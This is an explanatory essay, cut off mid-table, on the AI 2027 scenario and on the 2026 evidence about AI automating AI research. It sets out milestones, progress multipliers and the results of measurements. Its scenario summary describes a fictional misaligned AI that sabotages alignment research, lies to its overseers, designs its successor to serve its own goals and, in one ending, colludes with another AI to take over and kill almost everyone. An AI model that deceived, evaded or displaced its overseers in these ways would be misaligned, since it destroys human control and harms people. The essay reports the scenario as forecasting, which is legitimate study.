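# AI 2027 and the claim that automated AI research leads to a sudden jump in AI progress

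## What the AI 2027 scenario says

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story with specific dates. It follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. By December 2027 the company has artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. It gets there through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems then improve it faster, and years of progress take months or less.

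The idea is much older than the scenario. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

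AI 2027 gives dates and rates of progress for the intelligence explosion, which Good's passage does not. It also starts the explosion earlier, with systems that are better than people at writing code. AI surpasses people at everything else only at the end of the scenario, whereas Good's machine does so before the explosion begins.

### Authors, method and dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, published a shorter scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before chatbots were a consumer product. OpenAI hired him the following year. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research and run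 an advocacy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who forecasts chip production; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland described how the team wrote the scenario. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. More than a hundred people commented on the work.

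AI 2027 also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game in which eight to fourteen people simulate the arrival of human-level AI, starting from April 2027 in the scenario. The team chose that date because it is the last point that feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction.

Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates much of AI research and superintelligence. By Lifland's account in AXRP, the team made the computing-power forecast early and used it more or less directly in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, he says, when changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some milestones and otherwise mostly explain the authors' reasoning.

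The title has misled many readers about the date. In a note added in November 2025, *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was its team's modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date that an event is equally likely to come before or after. The mode was earlier than the medians because the probabilities were lopsided. As of April 2025, superhuman AI could not arrive much earlier than 2027, but it could easily arrive decades later. Alexander reported in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing and that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland's was around 2031 for broadly superhuman AI. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team has revised its dates more than once since.

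The team included some details that they thought were unlikely. Lifland explained that if a startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include one, and the story will be too calm. He recalled giving the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI systems perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

### Compute, software and the loop between them

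Following the story takes some vocabulary, because most of its numbers describe the speed of one ingredient of AI progress and not the whole.

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until its outputs score well on the training tasks. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *AI 2027* gives figures of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. One way to get a better model is to buy more chips and use more compute to train it.

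The other way is to get more out of each calculation. Software progress, which the authors call algorithmic progress, covers better training methods and better data, and it includes occasional changes of paradigm such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. A team that finds a method needing half the calculation for the same result has, for practical purposes, doubled its stock of chips. Forecasters combine the two ingredients in a single quantity:

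effective compute = training compute × gain from software progress

A company that quadruples its training compute and triples the efficiency of its methods raises its effective compute twelvefold. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of recent AI progress to increased compute and about half to more efficient methods.

Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas in many smaller training runs before the company commits to a large one. At one point in the scenario, the company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 25% for their experiments. Adding AI researchers does not add chips, so AI 2027 mentions experiment compute whenever it explains why progress is not even faster.

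Advances in either ingredient could in principle speed up further advances in it. AI could help design better chips and build the factories that make them, and those chips could then train better AI. But factories take years to build and equip, and regulation slows the automation of everything around them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes sceptics as picturing a loop like this that takes decades, in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses that to get smarter again.

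The software feedback loop doesn't require new factories. Once a new training method works, the company can use it on the chips already installed, and the model it produces can start on the next method straight away. An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms and data, with a roughly fixed stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion, and this is the kind AI 2027 describes. Lifland said the AI 2027 takeoff forecast left out any growth in the supply of chips.

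AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The figure includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It leaves out growth in training compute, so it overstates the acceleration of AI progress as a whole. If half of progress comes from software and AI speeds up only that half, a multiplier of *m* makes total progress (1 + *m*)/2 times as fast. A multiplier of 10 then makes total progress 5.5 times as fast, which AI 2027 rounds to about 5.

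The multiplier is also relative to the progress humans would make at the same point. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but only until the improvements run out. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI systems would run out after 18 to 37 days.

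### The story to October 2027

The fictional company is OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever American developer leads the field. Its rivals are three to nine months behind, and its Chinese competitor is DeepCent. The table gives the multiplier that AI 2027 assigns to OpenBrain at each stage.

| Date in the story | Leading system | Ability in AI research | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Fast on well-specified code, poor at even simple long tasks | 1.5 |
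| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly level with top experts at building experiments, weaker at choosing them | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than the best human, much faster and in many copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, more heavily used | Most human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's best internal systems | Match the best humans across all of AI research | 25 |
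| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In mid-2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, reach the public. They are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. Late that year OpenBrain releases a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and builds datacentres that could train one with 10²⁸. It also decides to concentrate on AI that is good at AI research, because whoever automates research first can get far ahead of everyone else. The rest of the plot depends on this decision, and Agent-1 is its first product. China, with about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, responds in mid-2026 by merging its leading researchers into one collective and sending most of its new chips to a single guarded site.

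By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of OpenBrain's software progress, and its successor, Agent-2, which OpenBrain keeps in-house, triples it. Agent-2 never finishes training, because OpenBrain updates its weights every day on new data generated by the previous day's version. It is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and implementing experiments. In research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, it matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist.

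In February, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's automated researcher. AI 2027 describes about 25 servers each leaking some 4% of the weights, with the active part of the operation taking less than two hours. DeepCent can now run the same automated researcher, so it immediately gains much of OpenBrain's acceleration. From then on the American lead is measured in months, which affects every later argument about slowing down.

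Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. The first is a new way for models to reason. Models in 2025 reason by writing words and reading them back, and each word fragment carries very little information. OpenBrain's new design instead feeds long lists of internal numbers back into the model. These lists carry perhaps a thousand times as much information, but people cannot read them. The second breakthrough is a way for a model to teach itself. OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies and keeps the best answers, then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly and repeats the process with the new model. This had worked for years on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code, and in the scenario it begins to work on tasks that require judgement.

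The result, in March 2027, is Agent-3, the story's superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times human speed. This only quadruples the rate of progress, because experiments still take time and someone still has to choose them. OpenBrain therefore uses its new coders to build training environments that teach research taste and large-scale teamwork. By June the company is making about a year of software progress every month. Its human researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, though removing them would still slow the work by half.

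In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence, AI at roughly human level in all areas, and sells a cheaper version of Agent-3. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4 and runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Together they supply the labour of 15 million researchers, each better than the best human. A shortage of chips for experiments limits the speedup in software progress to about fiftyfold, which means the company makes a year's progress every week.

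Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into its own alignment. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the project, and the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

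### The race and slowdown endings

At this point the reader chooses an ending. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's, and by the end of 2027 Agent-5 is superintelligent and advising the government. During 2028 it directs the conversion of factories until they produce a million robots a month. In 2029 it makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, and the two arrange to be replaced by a joint successor that serves them both. In mid-2030 this system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

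In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, catches them telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It goes back to systems that reason in readable English, which speed up research much less. The first of them, Safer-1, has a multiplier of 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. The president then uses emergency powers to move rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%. Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200 in February 2028, and Safer-4 is superintelligent in April. Humans stay in control, but power rests with a small committee of executives and officials.

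The authors consider the race ending more likely and recommend neither course. Lifland said that they wanted to show what success might look like, and that they tried for some time to write a version in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months but could not make the politics believable. The feedback loop differs little between the two endings. Both include the full intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives only four months later in the slower one.

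### The argument as five claims

To support the scenario's dates, Lifland argued that AI could fully automate coding by 2026 or early 2027, and that general superhuman AI could follow within months or a year. Each step rests on several assumptions that a reader might accept or reject separately. The argument consists of five claims in sequence.

1. AI can do novel science. The systems in the story discover training methods that nobody had before. A system that only applied known methods more quickly would save its users time, but it would use up the available improvements and then stall.

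2. AI can therefore do AI research. Good made the same move when he counted machine design among the intellectual activities. The authors begin with coding, where success is easy to check and data are plentiful. They lean on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend keeps steepening, AI would by March 2027 succeed four times in five at software tasks that take a skilled person years. Research taste comes later in the story because it is harder to train: feedback is slow and examples are few.

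3. Automated research speeds up software progress. Labour is only one input to research, so the authors have to estimate how much progress a given amount of extra labour buys, and they do so partly from surveys. As Alexander told it in Astral Codex Ten, they asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with a crowd of AI assistants and no additional chips, and most answered that it would go somewhat faster.

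4. The gain outruns the obstacles. Each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find, the chips available for experiments do not multiply along with the researchers, and some parts of the job may hold out against automation. For the loop to accelerate, AI systems must become better researchers faster than the research becomes difficult. The authors expect that they will, because many modest boosts compound once every new system helps to build the next.

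5. The result is a sharp break with the earlier trend. A loop could accelerate and still take twenty years over it. In the story nine months separate the superhuman coder of March 2027 from the superintelligence of December. Lifland links this speed to the early start: if coding falls to AI soon, then reaching that level took relatively little compute and software progress, and the remaining distance is probably short as well. Kokotajlo and his co-authors hold the pace loosely, all the same. They think it plausible that the changes they fit into 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, which gives a range from about ten weeks to five years.

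## From solving scientific problems to doing AI research

The argument for an intelligence explosion begins with the claims that AI can do novel science and that it can therefore do AI research. By late 2026, the first claim is hard to dispute, at least for mathematics. The second is harder to assess because AI research involves several kinds of work, and success in mathematics is good evidence about only some of them.

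A researcher who wants to train a language model to the same standard with less computing power first chooses a question, such as whether a model learns faster if it sees easy texts before hard ones. The researcher then designs an experiment, deciding how big a model to train, how many times to train it, and what to compare it with. Next, someone has to write the code, run it and deal with any crashes. Finally, the researcher interprets the result. If the new method saves 2% of the computing power, the researcher has to judge whether the saving is more than luck, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether the idea is worth another month of work.

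Coding and running experiments are implementation, where the goal is fixed and the hard part is reaching it. Choosing the question is selection, which takes skill because researchers can run only a small fraction of the possible experiments and must pick the few that will produce useful results. Design and interpretation need some of both. AI 2027 uses the same distinction when it describes Agent-2 as nearly as good as the top experts at building experiments but below average at judging which ones to build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, divides research slightly more finely, into six phases taken from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

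### The mathematics and computer science results of 2026

In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes their progress since then in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. A year later they could solve a few problems from high-school competitions, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sceptics could still reply that perhaps nobody had seriously tried to solve those problems, or that a similar solution had already been published.

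That reply doesn't work for what happened in the autumn, when an OpenAI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or whether those solutions can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and specialists had worked on it for decades.

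In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a long list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, must all hold at once. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰. Researchers knew faster methods, but the hypothesis held that even the best possible method needs a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent is a shrinking fraction of *n* as *n* grows. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for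 3-SAT* (2026), after one of its internal Claude models found the core algorithm with no human input.

There have been many more such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by an analyst writing as djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

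The 3-SAT algorithm is a new method rather than a faster use of known ones, so it is the kind of discovery that the AI 2027 scenario depends on. But it came in a field that requires no experiments, and people had already posed the problem.

### Patel's argument for transfer

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites some direct evidence from AI companies, including METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. But he changed his mind in large part because of what he saw in mathematics.

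Patel's argument starts from an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that AI is beginning to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepts this, but argues that since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, a system can make major discoveries without that ability.

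He then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding. One of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* dots can lie exactly one unit apart, and Patel thinks people care about that number mainly because the search for it might produce new theory. AI companies want a training recipe that works, and they will use one even without a theory to explain it. Patel adds that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, has needed little new theory in its fifteen years of rapid progress. Working through a long list of random conjectures would help mathematics only modestly, but the equivalent in AI research, trying every plausible change to the training method and keeping the ones that help, would be enormously valuable.

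Patel also thinks that AI research suits the strengths of current systems, which are persistent and know many neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified its central component, attention, as a way to spread training across more chips and to carry information across long passages of text. A system that had read all their papers and tried every combination might have invented the transformer first.

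The transformer is a weaker example than it looks, because we now know which pieces mattered. In 2015 attention was one promising component among many, and researchers had to choose whether to pursue it without knowing that it would matter. Patel would presumably answer that AI doesn't need to choose well if it can try everything, but that works only if each attempt takes few resources.

AI seems to be good at solving most kinds of well-posed mathematical problems. Patel concedes that its progress in mathematics has leaned towards results that are easy to verify, such as counterexamples, but Djbinder's count does not support this concession. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's broader success in solving problems does not weaken Ord's point about asking the questions.

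### Why research ideas are harder to check than proofs

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean with very little computation. Proofs in ordinary prose can also be checked fairly quickly. OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics on October 6, 2026. The next day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day.

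AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, works by rewarding a model for answers that pass a test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a skill that is hard to train this way. Success at that is poorly defined and takes a long time to confirm.

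Checking also helps when the trained system is in use. If a model finds a correct proof once in every hundred attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, and the checker can identify it. But suppose each attempt is a new training method that takes a thousand chips a week to test. Testing 300 of them would be very expensive, and the method that scored best might have done so by luck.

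Most AI research lies between these cases. Checking whether a program runs takes seconds. Testing whether a change to the training method improves a small model takes hours or days, but the result is a number. Finding out whether the same change will help the company's next flagship model costs much more, because methods that work at small scale sometimes fail at large scale. Experts may never agree on whether a line of research was worth the two years they spent on it.

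Patel's analogy with mathematics fits well at the end of this range where experiments are small and quick. How widely it applies depends on how many of the undiscovered improvements would show up in such experiments and then hold in large models. If most of them would, patient trial and error could replace much of the need for research taste, but if few would, someone still has to choose what to try.

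### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of AI's skill at implementation is METR's time horizon, which AI 2027 used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. METR times skilled people on software tasks. These people know the field but not the particular project. An AI model then attempts the same tasks. It usually succeeds at the short ones and fails more often as they get longer, so METR fits a curve relating the time a task takes people to the model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

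A time horizon is measured in human working time, not the model's. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at jobs that would take a person 12 hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) applied this method to twelve leading models and is the source of the seven-month doubling time that AI 2027 cites. The 50% horizon roughly triples each year at that rate and grows eightfold at the more recent four-month rate.

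METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but in 2026 the best models began to exceed what that set could measure too. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest 50% horizon would be around 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks of that length, and for many of them it had estimated the human time rather than measured it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what the existing tasks could measure.

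The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences in how fast people work would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

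Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily more difficult after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons a few years ago probably came from models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

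For AI research, the more important limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks had clear goals, and a program could usually check whether the model had reached them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress on the checkable tasks remained exponential, according to Newsroom America, but models were still weaker at the tasks that call for judgement.

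### Success rates inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's tasks were prepared for testing. OpenAI has also measured how its coding agents do on the tasks its researchers actually give them. The company explained in September that an AI classifier reviews the records of this work, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

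In November OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title. It estimates that, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, as The Rundown AI notes, so some of the improvement could come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

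The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for serving models, which means running them for users after training. Both kinds of work are implementation, and the second is ordinary, economically important engineering, so selection is not the only problem that remains.

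These numbers are also far below METR's. On METR's tasks, the length at which the best models succeed about half the time is at least 16 human hours. On the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate, agents already succeed slightly less than half the time at two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% reliability, where the gap is larger. He converts models' scores on a general benchmark index into METR-style horizons, which are 33 times as long as the same models' horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as their horizon inside Google. For the best models available on September 1, his conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

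Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading, but they may just measure something different from the tasks researchers delegate to agents. A benchmark task comes with full instructions and a pass mark, whereas a researcher's request is often vague, depends on months of background that the agent lacks, and may turn out to be impossible, in which case a failure reveals little about the agent's skill. The delegated tasks are still better evidence of whether AI can take over AI research, because that research consists of similarly vague tasks.

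Anthropic measures how much of the work its models do, rather than how often they succeed. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index for this, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories and subcategories. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the AI's part in it from 0 to 5.

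At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning that it does most of the task from a broad instruction and a person only supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and asks an engineer whether to put it into use. When tasks are weighted by the human time they take, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached level 5, at which no person is involved.

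The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is large, but its size depends on where the threshold for level 4 is set. If many tasks were already close to level 4 in February, a moderate improvement in the model could have brought them all to that level at about the same time. Anthropic also used its own product to rate its own product. The index supports, with some confidence, the more modest conclusion that Anthropic's staff now give Claude whole jobs where they used to give it parts of jobs.

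### Tests of research judgement

According to Newsroom America, one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update was to design new AI evaluations, which is the job of METR's own researchers. Those researchers scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful.

Designing an evaluation is a good test of selection, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. Being useful to METR's staff is a demanding standard, and a model could fall short of it and still be some help. Even so, none of these models produced an evaluation the staff wanted, although they can often complete a day or two of well-specified programming.

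In another of METR's tasks, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is very different from machine learning, but the result suggests a problem with Patel's picture of AI as a tireless searcher. A system that makes a hundred attempts gains little if it can't recognise the best one. If a quick test can score each attempt, the system can pick the highest scorer, but otherwise it has to rely on its own judgement.

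The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but he said a fuller understanding needs much more work. Part of the difficulty is that testing judgement takes a lot of expert time. Suppose experts chose the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs, and a model had to predict their choices. Guessing would score 50 on average, and luck would typically move the score by about five points, so even a score of 60 would be only just distinguishable from guessing. The score would also measure agreement with the experts rather than how the research turned out, so a model with unusual but sound judgement could score badly.

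### Which steps of AI research AI does now

Under supervision, AI does much of the work of coding and running experiments in AI research. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers find agents especially good at fixing faults in internal research systems. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. AI is also good at reproducing existing research. On CORE-Bench, where models must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data, Anthropic reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

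Supervising AI agents still takes effort. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the first half of 2026 needed at least one human intervention.

AI's ability to design research is more doubtful. The 3-SAT algorithm shows that AI can come up with a new method when a proof can show whether it works, but METR's evaluation task suggests that AI's designs are not yet worth using when no such check exists. The evidence on interpreting results is also mixed. Agents monitor training runs well, but deciding which results matter takes judgement, and models did worse than people when METR had them grade arguments.

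People still choose the research questions. OpenAI sorted the text that its agents produce by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This measure understates planning somewhat because plans are shorter than code, but Anthropic found a similar division when it counted decisions in sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Those sessions cover all kinds of programming, and they show what people delegate, which may be less than what the AI could do.

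The ideas behind new models are starting to come from AI as well as people. Globaia, summarising METR's assessment of Anthropic, reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers there describe "signs of life". At OpenAI, researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training. One of them had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

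## How AI 2027 calculates the speed-up from automated research

No company has yet run AI research without human researchers, so we can only estimate how fast it would go. AI 2027's estimate comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the story's supplements. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimate how long the leading company would then take to reach superintelligence. Their median is about a year.

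AI 2027 divides AI progress into three gaps between four milestones. For each gap, it estimates how many years human researchers would need to cross it without help from AI, and how many times faster the work goes with the AI the company has by then. Dividing the years by the speed gives calendar time, so four years of human work at ten times the speed takes about five months. AI 2027 assumes the company has only the chips it had when it trained the superhuman coder, so all the gains come from software.

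### The four milestones

A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding in AI research. It carries out experiments, but people may still have to choose them. The definition covers cost, numbers and speed as well as skill:

- Using 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers.
- Each agent, on average, finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.
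- The agents know enough different specialities to beat other top coders by the same margin in their own fields.

The speed refers to how quickly work is finished, so an agent that types a hundred times as fast as a person but often has to start again might not qualify. A system that matched the best coder in skill but cost too much to run in large numbers would not qualify either. Time spent waiting for experiments does not count against a system's speed.

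A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements for the whole job, including the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to have computing power equal to about 10 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit. They think 5% of that could run 200,000 copies of the SAR, the number in the story. The copies would do the work of 50,000 agents at the required speed. That is about 30 times the number of researchers Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to employ.

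A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best human is above the company's median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of a researcher's work. If the best researcher is worth four times the median one, that is two doublings, so a SIAR has to be four doublings above the best researcher, or worth sixteen times as much. It must also meet the requirements for numbers and speed.

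Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends this to every cognitive task, and the comparison is with whole professions rather than one company's staff. An ASI exceeds the best professional in each field by twice as much as that person exceeds the median professional.

The team has since loosened its definition of SAR. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) requires a SAR only to match a staff of researchers who are all as good as the company's best, not to be 30 times faster or more numerous. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A SAR date in a recent forecast therefore refers to an easier milestone than one from April 2025.

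### What the progress multiplier compares

The multipliers in the story measure how many times faster software progress is with AI help than without it. For the comparison, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a second version of the company that gets no help from any AI made after 2024. Neither version may significantly increase its computing power.

AI 2027 lets the second company use AI in fixed roles, such as generating training data, but not to think of experiments, rank them or write the code. A complete ban would make the comparison useless, because the company's researchers need AI models to experiment on. AI 2027 also gives the second company the human staff that OpenBrain would have had if hiring had followed the old trend. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, without improving its AI.

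The multiplier does not account for ideas getting harder to find over time, which the human-only years are supposed to cover. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that one can divide the years by the multiplier because both describe research from the same starting point, so the people and the AI systems have the same easy discoveries still to make.

### A multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder

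Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder (SC) makes coding about 100 times faster, counting the number of copies and their skill as well as their speed. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that don't get faster limit the overall speed-up, though Kokotajlo and Lifland think that choosing better experiments can get around this limit.

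They then list the ways in which almost unlimited coding could get more out of the same chips, and guess a factor for each.

| Effect | Reason | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | The company can give its chips to its most important project without leaving them idle | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams put extra work into testing ideas cheaply | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | Agents find bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
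| Fancier experiments | One run can test more variables | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | Copies of one system share its blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

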